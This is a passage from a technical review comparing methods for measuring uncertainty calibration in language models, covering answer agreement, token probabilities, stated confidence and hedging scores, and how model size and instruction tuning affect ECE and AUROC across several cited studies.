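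*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with three others on 12 open models of roughly 8 to 120 billion parameters. Seven are instruction-tuned, and five have further training in reasoning. The seven datasets include school science (ARC and SciQ), graduate-level science (GPQA), university textbook problems (SciBench) and elementary maths (GSM8K and SVAMP).

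The study used 250 questions from each dataset, treating the easy and hard parts of ARC as separate datasets, and generated ten responses per prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options in its own prompt, which made the task more like an open question. The 685,000 responses cover only 2,000 different questions, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of responses.

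All four methods scored the same stored responses, so differences between them can't come from one method having easier answers to score. That could have happened when Aichberger and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to beam search.

The four methods were stated confidence, P(True), CCP multiplied over the whole response, and *answer agreement*. Answer agreement scores a response by the share of the ten responses that reach the same final answer as it does, so if seven responses end in 42, each of them gets a confidence of 0.7.

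Answer agreement was the only method whose confidence matched accuracy well across model families and datasets. The confidence stated by instruction-tuned models was high whether their answers were right or wrong. P(True) was mostly close to 0 or 1 and had no meaningful relation to correctness in the calibration plots. Müller and colleagues link this to their finding in another experiment that instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one token.

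CCP failed mainly because of response length. The table gives the average response length in tokens for some of the datasets. The last column is illustrative and assumes every token has a value of 0.99.

| Dataset | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models | Product for instruction-tuned models at 0.99 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 205 | 398 | 0.13 |
| GSM8K | 273 | 610 | 0.06 |
| SciQ | 355 | 830 | 0.03 |
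| MMLU | 500 | 1,310 | 0.007 |
| SciBench | 1,029 | 4,086 | 0.00003 |
| GPQA | 1,123 | 4,194 | 0.00001 |

Because the score is a product, a single mistake by the NLI model also affects the whole score, and grammatical words dilute the signal from the words that matter. These problems are consistent with CCP's good results on biographies in LM-Polygraph, where each product covered one claim.

### Limits of the calibration result

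Müller and colleagues left out many methods, including DegMat, because calibration requires a score between 0 and 1, although DegMat as defined earlier does fall in that range. They excluded semantic entropy partly because it requires a lot of computation. When they tried splitting long scientific answers into claims, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial ones, each of which needed its own check. They show that answer agreement is better calibrated than three rather different methods, but because of these exclusions they don't compare it with the methods most similar to it.

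The yes-or-no format also favors answer agreement. If the ten judgements of one option split seven to three, the seven get a confidence of 0.7 and the three get 0.3. If the majority is right in 80% of such splits, accuracy is 80% at a confidence of 0.7 and 20% at 0.3, because the minority is right exactly when the majority is wrong. The lower half of the calibration curve therefore mirrors the upper half, and the curve rises from one half to the other whenever majorities are usually right. An even split gives a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of exactly 50%. The arithmetic questions don't have this symmetry, so good calibration on them is stronger evidence.

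Müller and colleagues summarise a calibration plot by computing the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. Every non-empty bin has the same weight, so if 98% of 10,000 stated confidences are in the top bin, the 200 responses in the other nine bins largely determine the correlation. ECE has the opposite weakness because the top bin would dominate it, and Müller and colleagues warn against relying on ECE alone.

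Good calibration doesn't guarantee the best ranking. Suppose P(True) is 0.999 for every right response and 0.991 for every wrong one. A calibration plot with wide bins puts both scores in the top bin and has a single point, but AUROC is 1. Müller and colleagues argue correctly that recalibration can't recover information the scores no longer contain. However, a plot with wide bins can't show whether the scores within the top bin are usefully ordered. AUROC can, and they plot it too, though they recommend answer agreement specifically for users who need calibrated confidences.

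Müller and colleagues used the same temperature throughout and argue that testing others would add little because temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary. But answer agreement measures this variation, and at temperature zero every confidence would be 1. Good calibration at one temperature therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration at another.

Müller and colleagues' result also conflicts with earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues. As Müller and colleagues describe it, that work found that base models' answers were well calibrated when grouped by meaning, but that written reasoning and instruction tuning both broke this calibration. Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of this finding, even though their models are instruction-tuned or trained to reason, and all write long solutions. Differences in models or task format could explain the conflict, and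 the symmetry of the yes-or-no questions may contribute to it.

Answer agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, when a question has several valid readings, or when the software groups answers incorrectly. Müller and colleagues found no sign that any of these was a systematic problem in their data. A language model grouped the SciBench answers, which have units and can take different forms. To check their use of such models, they had three models judge 10,000 responses to MMLU questions, and all three agreed on 97.7%. MMLU questions are multiple choice and so easier to judge, which means grouping on SciBench may be less reliable.

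### Long outputs with an answer key

Agreement between final answers doesn't show which part of a long answer is wrong. Amit and colleagues built the SALT benchmark to test scores for individual parts. A program generates each problem and its only correct output, which splits into small units such as the entries of a matrix. A unit of the model's answer counts as right if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the correct output.

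| Task | What the model writes | Outputs | Units | Average units per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The result of running a Python function | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable it can deduce | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
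| DNA translation | The complement of each letter in a sequence | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

The benchmark's outputs are lists, and those for matrix multiplication have only about three entries. It measures how well a score detects errors in structured output, which may differ from how well the score detects them in prose.

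Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Scores computed from each unit's token probabilities were significantly better than stated confidence at both calibration and ranking. The best score for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens (the log of its sequence likelihood). Several scores were almost tied for calibration.

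So sequence likelihood can still beat other token-probability scores in a long output if it is computed over one small part at a time. The comparison doesn't establish that it beats agreement between samples, which the main tests didn't include.

The ranking of the scores on whole lines in SALT carried over to some other tasks. Its rank correlation with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Its agreement with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was weak and depended on how Amit and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities.

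### Finding the wrong part

Amit and colleagues compute AUROC in two ways. *Macro-AUROC* compares right and wrong units from all outputs together, while *micro-AUROC* compares only units from the same output. Suppose an easy output has nine right units and one wrong one, all with a confidence of 0.9, and a hard output has one right unit and nine wrong ones, all with a confidence of 0.5. Macro-AUROC is 0.90, since most right units come from the easy output. Micro-AUROC is 0.50, because right and wrong units in the same output have the same confidence.

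Choosing which line of an answer to check requires a high micro-AUROC. For single units, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, so some did no better than guessing. Macro-AUROC was clearly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. One reason may be that a longer line has more chances for an error and a lower total log-probability. If each unit independently has a 90% chance of being right, a line of two units is fully right 81% of the time and a line of eight 43% of the time.

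The marking rule may explain some of the poor results for single units. If a model leaves out the tenth letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter moves one place forward, and most no longer match the key. But each is still the correct complement of a neighbouring letter, so the model has good reason to give it a high probability. Models got only 37.8% of the DNA units right on average, which is low for such a simple task. Amit and colleagues found that realigning the outputs before marking affected the results on some tasks, but they consider the strict rule more realistic.

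Errors also make later errors more likely. When 15% of the earlier units in an output were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This pattern could arise just because some problems are harder, so Amit and colleagues used the DNA task to test whether errors cause later errors. They corrected or corrupted earlier letters in a model's output and had the model write the next letter again. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Errors across the whole earlier output had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters alone.

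Length had a separate effect, but 95% of the estimated drop in accuracy occurred by about 67 letters. A unit's score might therefore improve if it also used the scores of earlier units. The functions Amit and colleagues compared use only the unit's own tokens.

### More accurate answers, worse ranking

Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in reasoning training, and instruction-tuned models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but it lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so that drop would take an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.61. Reasoning prompts had smaller effects than reasoning training. The improvement in calibration disappeared once Amit and colleagues accounted for the higher accuracy, which suggests that reasoning didn't improve the confidence scores themselves.

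One possible explanation is the difference between P(a | r), the probability of the answer given the reasoning, and P(a), its overall probability. SALT's scores use only the tokens of the final output. After a long chain of reasoning, the model may copy much of that output from the reasoning, and copied tokens have a high probability whether the result is right or wrong. The errors that remain after reasoning may also be harder to detect than the ones it removes.

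Ou and colleagues' results support the first explanation. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning on TriviaQA, sequence likelihood ranked answers less well, but DegMat, which compares several answers, ranked them better. So reasoning doesn't seem to make errors undetectable in general. However, they tested smaller models on different tasks, so this isn't a direct test of SALT's result.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

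Most long texts have no final answer or answer key. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 comparison across several models and datasets, divides the methods for such texts into three stages: splitting the response into units, scoring each unit, and combining the scores into one for the whole response. The paper focuses on black-box scores that measure how consistent a unit is with other sampled responses.

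Choices at the second stage can change a score considerably. Suppose a biography gives a birth year, and of ten other sampled biographies, five give the same year, one gives a different year and four give none. The claim's support is 5/10 if those four count against it and 5/6 if they are excluded. Counting them penalises minor details that most biographies leave out, but excluding them may leave the score dependent on very few samples.

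The third stage, which combines the confidences of individual claims into one score, matters just as much. If nine claims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.20, the average is 0.88, the minimum is 0.20 and the product is 0.13. The average suits a reader who wants to know what share of the text is true. The minimum or the product suits a reader who needs every claim to be true, though the product again falls with length. A comparison between two complete methods can show which stage made the difference only if the other two stages are the same.

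LM-Polygraph's biography test, in which CCP did well, compared only white-box scores at the second stage. A fair comparison with methods that measure consistency between samples would use the same claims, the same correctness labels and a fixed rule for claims that other samples don't mention.

### Essays, summaries and advice

The tests of answer agreement and SALT both depend on output that a program can mark or group easily. Müller and colleagues chose such tasks because errors by a judge would be hard to separate from errors in a model's confidence. All their questions are in English, and they didn't test code generation.

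For advice, several different answers may be acceptable. If five samples recommend repairing a car and five recommend replacing it, agreement is low even if both choices are reasonable. A response can also be wrong because it omits something, such as a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Scoring each claim can't reveal the omission, because the missing warning has no tokens to score. SALT measures omissions, but only because the answer key lists everything the output should contain.

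Summaries have the same problem with omissions. LM-Polygraph's results for summaries may also not apply to models that summarise well, because the models it tested summarised poorly.

It is also unclear whether any of these scores would help a reader of a long text. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025), a position paper, points out that few studies test uncertainty scores with people making real decisions. Such a study could use essays or pages of advice and measure whether readers who see the scores find more errors than readers who don't, and how often the scores lead them to doubt a correct passage.

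## How the scores change with model size

A larger model usually gets more answers right, but its remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to find. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that P(True) improved as models grew. Later results are less consistent. In Ou and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, P(True) improved between the two Qwen3 sizes but stayed near chance at both Llama 3.2 sizes. On the programming problems in HumanEval, its AUROC rose from 0.36 to 0.53 on Llama and fell from 0.70 to 0.64 on Qwen3, though the drop is within the margins of error.

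### One test for 80 models

Two sizes per family are too few to show a trend. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. They prompted each model to give a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure.

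Each response gets three uncertainty scores. The token-probability score is one minus the reciprocal of perplexity, so it ranks responses in the same order as perplexity. Stated confidence is the confidence number the model wrote in its response. For the *hedging score*, a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, is given the question and the response without that confidence number, and rates how certain the response sounds.

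Tao and colleagues left sampling-based methods out of the main comparison because they require more computation, but tested answer agreement on Qwen3 using ten extra samples per question. The table gives AUROC for the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched off.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Hedging | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
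| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 32 billion | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Stated confidence was barely better than guessing at 0.6 billion parameters, improved quickly up to 4 billion, and then stopped improving. Token probability changed less smoothly with size, and at 8 billion it fell back to its level at 0.6 billion. Even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached only 0.73 for stated confidence and 0.70 for token probability. Answer agreement was the only score in the table still clearly improving at 32 billion.

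In other model families, the scores level off at larger sizes or do not level off within the sizes tested. This table compares the smallest and largest models for which Tao and colleagues give comparable results.

| Family | Token probability | Stated confidence | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion | 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.77 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.76 to 0.73 |
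| Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion | No value at 27 billion | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.75 to 0.75 |

Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the same AUROC for stated confidence as Qwen3 with 8 billion. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion scored only 0.64. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of this score across model families.

Model size is also ambiguous for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Its AUROC was about 0.04 higher than that of the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model for all three single-response scores, and 0.03 lower for answer agreement. Tao and colleagues rightly treat this as a hint, since it compares only one pair of models.

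### Why hedging looks best on small models

Averaged over all 80 models, the hedging score beat the next best score by roughly 10% in both AUROC and ECE. Most of this lead comes from weaker models, so it would have been smaller with fewer small models in the set. On the first version of Mistral 7B, token probability and stated confidence were no better than guessing, while hedging reached 0.76. On GPT-4.1, hedging and stated confidence tied at 0.75, and on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, stated confidence led 0.78 to 0.74.

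Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignore the instructions or express no uncertainty, and that the judge tends to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses are also wrong, so the hedging score ranks them well, but Tao and colleagues don't think that small models are better at expressing doubt. On their account, the score partly measures whether the model followed the prompt.

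One problem with this explanation is that Tao and colleagues dropped every response from which their software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. They excluded an average of 17% of responses, and up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The worst failures to follow instructions therefore can't have contributed to that model's AUROC, although milder ones could have. The exclusions also mean that small and large models were scored on different sets of questions. As a check, they showed that random halves of the dataset give similar results to the whole, but the excluded responses were not a random selection.

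The judge may also have been recognising wrong answers. It is given the question, and the judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, gets 79% of MMLU-Pro right, compared with 25% for the smallest Qwen3. A judge that can answer the question correctly might give a wrong answer a low rating whatever its wording, and this would help most with models much weaker than the judge. Tao and colleagues tested the judge on hedged statements that nobody could verify, such as a claim about a friend's leather jacket, so their test can't rule this out. A better test would change the answer in a response while keeping the rest of the wording the same. If the judge responds only to hedging, its rating wouldn't change.

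### Accuracy rises to meet a fixed confidence

ECE fell with size for all three scores in the Qwen3 family, but this needn't mean that larger models are better at judging their own answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. Larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often, not because they expressed more doubt, and the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests.

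A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer has an ECE of 0.56 if it is right 34% of the time and 0.02 if it is right 88% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Gemma 3 12B came close to the second case on ARC, with an accuracy of 89%, an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.51.

The same pattern appears in Tao and colleagues' results. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

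| Qwen3 parameters | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 32 billion | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

The sum hardly changes while accuracy nearly triples. These models seem to have stated about 90% on average whatever their size.

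Calibration that depends on accuracy gets worse on harder questions. In Shen's tests, Qwen2.5 14B had an ECE of 0.02 on ARC, where it was right 92% of the time, and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, where it was right 78% of the time.

Shen also tested whether stated confidence could be used to guarantee a limit on the error rate. The procedure uses 200 marked questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate is below 20%, with 95% certainty. It found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, and for none when the limit was 10%. Two of the three were on ARC, with models that had error rates below 20% even without a threshold. The threshold made much difference only for Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where the model answered 44% of the questions and got 14% of those wrong, compared with 22% overall.

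Tao and colleagues argue that answering accurately and estimating uncertainty well are separate abilities. Their main example is the largest Qwen3 in reasoning mode, which had excellent uncertainty scores despite an accuracy of 67%, according to the paper's text. The full results instead list 88%, higher than DeepSeek-R1's 85%. The lower figure may count the dropped responses as wrong. If 88% is right, the example no longer supports the argument.

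### Lower uncertainty without better calibration

Ou and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates fall as models get larger, and call this an empirical scaling law. Lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean better calibration, so the table gives ECE for the smaller and then the larger model in each family, from their TriviaQA results without written reasoning.

| Score | Qwen3, 1.7 to 4 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 to 3 billion |
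|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.52 to 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.52 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.57 to 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.06 |
| DegMat | 0.50 to 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.63 to 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.44 |

ECE fell for 15 of the 16 methods in each family, so the inference is usually right on this dataset. The exception on Llama, sequence likelihood, shows why it can fail. The likelihoods of the Llama answers seem to have been near zero, as noted earlier, so their ECE is the share of right answers, which rose from 29% to 52%. Stated confidence, by contrast, stayed near 0.9, so rising accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

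Changes in ranking ability don't match changes in calibration either. On Llama, the ECE of mean token entropy fell by three quarters, but its AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.59. Stated confidence on Llama became better calibrated but worse at ranking, with AUROC falling from 0.60 to 0.52. On Qwen3, P(True) became much better at ranking but slightly worse calibrated.

### Three models at equal accuracy

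Comparing models that have the same number of right answers removes the effect of accuracy on the scores. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. The comparison used only the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong. On these questions, the Brier score got worse with size, mostly between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

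On the full set of questions, the largest model did best. When the uncertainty score used the model's state after answering, the Brier score was 0.27 for Phi-4 and 0.42 for Llama. But Phi-4 also answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with only 37% for Llama.

The scores in this comparison came from trained estimators, so they don't measure the models' own confidence. Hager and colleagues fitted each estimator on 1,000 easy questions, and every model got more than 90% of them right. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on such questions, so its estimator has fewer wrong answers to learn from. On a similar easy test, Llama got 7% wrong and Phi-4 only 2%.

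Another of their results supports this explanation. They also fitted estimators on altered copies of the models, for example copies with random noise added to cause more mistakes. When they applied these estimators to the original models, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The larger models' worse scores may therefore be a side effect of easy training data. Differences in how the models were trained could also be responsible, since the three models come from three families. The filter also keeps only questions that were easy for all the models or hard for all of them.

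### Whether generated text is as predictable as human text

Calibration can also refer to the text a model generates, with no right or wrong answers involved. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare how predictable a model finds its own text and human text:

error = | average of −ln p on the model's text − average of −ln p on human text |

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token. The two averages should be equal, but the text each base model generated became less predictable to that model as it got longer, while human text stayed about equally predictable throughout.

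Cao and colleagues measured this error in four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that it followed a power law, error ∝ (parameters)ᵇ. For encyclopedia articles and stories, b was about 0 in the older families and −0.13 in the newer ones. For programs, b was about −0.2 and −0.35, respectively. A model 100 times larger has 55% of the smaller model's error if b = −0.13, and 20% if b = −0.35.

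Their explanation is that a model sometimes generates a rare token it saw only once in training, and this unfamiliar context makes its later predictions worse. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/rᵅ, the chance of generating a token seen only once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For programs, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

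Cao and colleagues' result suggests a problem for entropy scores on long prose from base models, because part of the entropy comes from drift during writing, and larger models may not drift much less. The result gives no basis for predicting how ECE on questions will change with size.

### Prediction sets answer another question

Ye and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that larger models may be more uncertain than smaller ones, which seems to contradict the trend in Tao and colleagues' results. It measures uncertainty by the size of a *prediction set*, with larger sets meaning more uncertainty. For each multiple-choice question, the set contains every option whose probability is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen on separate questions so that the set contains the right option in, say, 90% of cases.

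One model can have smaller prediction sets than another but be worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a model answers questions with six options and is right 80% of the time. On every question, it gives its top option a probability of 0.7 and its second option 0.2, and whenever the top option is wrong, the second is right. It needs only two options per question to reach 90% coverage, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never changes.

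The second model is nearly certain, and always right, on 60% of the questions. On the other 40%, it divides its probability almost equally among all six options, and its top option is right half the time. To reach 90% coverage, its prediction sets must include all six options on these questions, so they average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 options. All its errors are on these questions, and its AUROC is 0.88 if these questions are treated as tied. The second model is more uncertain by set size, but its confidence is far more useful for deciding which answers to check.

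### Whether the best method changes too

In Tao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, size changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. At 0.6 billion parameters, hedging had an AUROC 0.13 higher than answer agreement. The two were level at 4 and 8 billion, and at 32 billion answer agreement was 0.11 higher. Tao and colleagues call the improvement in AUROC from sampling relatively marginal, which fits the results at 4 and 8 billion but not at 32 billion. Answer agreement requires ten extra responses per question, however, and it was unusually easy to measure in these tests because the answers were multiple-choice letters.

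In Ou and colleagues' TriviaQA results, the ranking of methods by AUROC also changed a lot with model size on Qwen3. Sequence likelihood rose from 11th of 16 methods at 1.7 billion parameters to second at 4 billion, and P(True) rose from joint 12th to first. On Llama 3.2 the order barely changed, and the same seven methods, all of which compare samples, were the top seven at both sizes. The ranking on a small model can therefore hold for a larger one in the same family, but it doesn't always.

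Reasoning mode changed the order again. When Tao and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3, token probability had the highest AUROC of the three single-response scores on all five ordinary models, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. At 32 billion, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for both hedging and stated confidence. On the 30-billion mixture-of-experts model, all three scores had an AUROC of 0.79. Amit and colleagues had found that reasoning lowered AUROC, but they scored only the tokens of the final output, while Tao and colleagues scored the generated response.

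These comparisons are hard to extend to the strongest closed models because most companies don't publish parameter counts, and the closed models in Tao and colleagues' study date from spring 2025 or earlier. But OpenAI's three versions of GPT-4.1 have a known order, from nano through mini to the full model. Accuracy rose at each step, from 64% to 76% to 79%, while AUROC was highest for mini. In the same order, AUROC was 0.71, 0.77 and 0.75 for stated confidence, and 0.70, 0.73 and 0.68 for token probability.

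## Base models against instruction-tuned models

Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it further, in one or more steps. *Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the objective of predicting the next token but applies it to example answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards the model for answers that people would prefer, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts its probabilities using pairs of better and worse answers. Testing one model before and after these steps keeps its size and original training text the same, which comparisons between model families can't do.

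### Early results on closed models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a model before and after instruction tuning. According to Müller and colleagues, GPT-4's ECE rose after tuning, but OpenAI did not analyse how the distribution of the model's probabilities had changed. The comparison covered only GPT-4, and OpenAI withheld its training method, so outsiders couldn't tell which step had raised the ECE.

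*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared sources of confidence in models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, the confidence the models stated was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Both scores came from tuned models, so the comparison doesn't measure how tuning affected either one.

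### The probability of a single letter

Müller and colleagues extended OpenAI's comparison to 19 open models in an experiment separate from their tests of long solutions. The models answered 25,316 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. They answered each question with a single letter, and the confidence score was the probability the model assigned to that letter. Reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first, and their score came from the letter at the end.

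Base models often fail to continue the prompt with a letter. With the prompt used for the main results, they gave the four letters a total of 24% of their probability on average, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues therefore divided each letter's probability by the total for all four. If a base model gives A 0.15, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.01, the total is 0.24, and the confidence in A becomes 0.15/0.24, or 0.625. Without this step, the score would partly measure how well the model followed the answer format.

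Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families. Many tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one letter on almost every question, which Müller and colleagues call *polarisation*. It can arise from the way the software converts logits, z, to probabilities:

P(A) = exp(z_A) ÷ (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D))

If A's logit is 1 higher than each of the other three, its probability is 0.48. A lead of 5 gives 0.98, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9999. Once most leads are large, the probabilities are almost the same, even if the leads differ between questions.

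ECE can hide this problem because it then depends mainly on accuracy, as it does for the Qwen3 models, whose stated confidences are nearly constant. Müller and colleagues found higher ECE on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU and attribute the difference to the number of reasoning steps, but lower accuracy alone would also raise the ECE of a polarised model.

### Five pairs and six reasoning models

Müller and colleagues could compare only five matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models in the study are all reasoning models without a base version, and they had to leave out the base version of Gemma 3 because the answer letters were not among its 20 most probable tokens. Mistral's instruction-tuned models are the exception to polarisation, so at most three pairs, from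 two developers, can support the claim that later training causes it. In the Llama 3 and Mistral Small pairs, the two models also come from slightly different releases.

The prompt suited tuned models better than base models. Müller and colleagues tried four designs and chose the one that gave the answer letters the highest total probability, averaged over the three kinds of model. The chosen prompt begins with detailed instructions. A plainer design, with only solved questions, raised the letters' total from 24% to 59% for base models but lowered it from 99% to 36% for tuned ones. It isn't clear which way the choice biases the comparison. Confusion about the format could add noise to a base model's probabilities, but it could also make them more even and therefore less overconfident.

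The six reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and had polarised letter probabilities. Qwen3 and the two DeepSeek-R1 models considered several options, their final probabilities stayed more spread out, and their calibration was mostly as good as that of base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the developers haven't disclosed enough to test this. The developer alone can't explain it, since Magistral's probabilities were polarised but those of Mistral's instruction-tuned models were not.

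Magistral's result needs particular caution. The model usually kept reasoning without reaching an answer, so Müller and colleagues cut its reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to reply with one letter. The probability of that letter may not reflect how the model would have answered if it had finished reasoning.

### Qwen3 before and after tuning

Tao and colleagues' full results don't fully support their claim that tuning lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all three of their scores at every model size. The claim, which appears to contradict the finding that tuning harms calibration, concerns six Qwen3 models that they tested in both base and tuned form, among 80 models in total. Each cell of the table gives the base model's result first and the tuned model's second.

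| Parameters | Accuracy | Token probability, ECE | Token probability, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.275 / 0.248 | 0.546 / 0.579 | 0.575 / 0.570 | 0.711 / 0.663 | 0.501 / 0.526 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.374 / 0.399 | 0.435 / 0.539 | 0.560 / 0.616 | 0.539 / 0.499 | 0.538 / 0.584 |
| 4 billion | 0.526 / 0.529 | 0.324 / 0.418 | 0.573 / 0.654 | 0.403 / 0.370 | 0.643 / 0.691 |
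| 8 billion | 0.556 / 0.587 | 0.310 / 0.363 | 0.565 / 0.572 | 0.359 / 0.320 | 0.660 / 0.712 |
| 14 billion | 0.593 / 0.632 | 0.270 / 0.292 | 0.595 / 0.700 | 0.335 / 0.266 | 0.624 / 0.704 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 0.604 / 0.662 | 0.253 / 0.269 | 0.558 / 0.733 | 0.324 / 0.264 | 0.637 / 0.733 |

After tuning, stated confidence improved in both ECE and AUROC in all six pairs. Token probability improved in AUROC in five pairs, but its ECE got worse in all six. The hedging score improved in ECE in four pairs and in AUROC in five. In both studies, then, tuning generally harmed the calibration of token probabilities, although Tao and colleagues state the opposite in their summary.

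If the models are overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy again estimates their average confidence. For token probability, this estimate rose from 0.81–0.87 in the five larger base models to 0.92–0.95 after tuning, while accuracy rose by at most 0.06. Tuning thus made these models assign higher probability to their wording without making them much more accurate.

Results from Tao and colleagues give some support to the Mistral exception. They tested the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 and the tuned version of its close relative, Mistral Small 3. The tuned model had the lower ECE for token probability (0.275 against 0.308), but its accuracy was also 5 percentage points higher, which is enough to account for the difference in ECE.

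The same pairs can be used to check Tian and colleagues' results. In all six base models, token probability had a lower ECE than stated confidence. After tuning, stated confidence had the lower ECE in five of the six, but only by 2% to 12%, whereas Tian and colleagues often saw ECE halved. The two studies used different models and questions, and Tao and colleagues' token-probability score covers an explanation as well as an answer.

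### Why the ranking results are harder to compare

That difference in scores matters a great deal for AUROC. Müller and colleagues used the probability of one letter, while Tao and colleagues averaged over a whole written response. Suppose a response has 60 tokens, and the 59 tokens besides the answer letter have an average probability of 0.93. Raising the letter's probability from 0.60 to 0.99 raises the averaged score only from about 0.92 to 0.93, so polarisation of the letter's probability would barely affect that score.

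The higher AUROC after tuning must therefore come mostly from the explanation, possibly because tuned models write in a more uniform style, so an improbable token is more often a sign of a mistake and less often an unusual choice of words.

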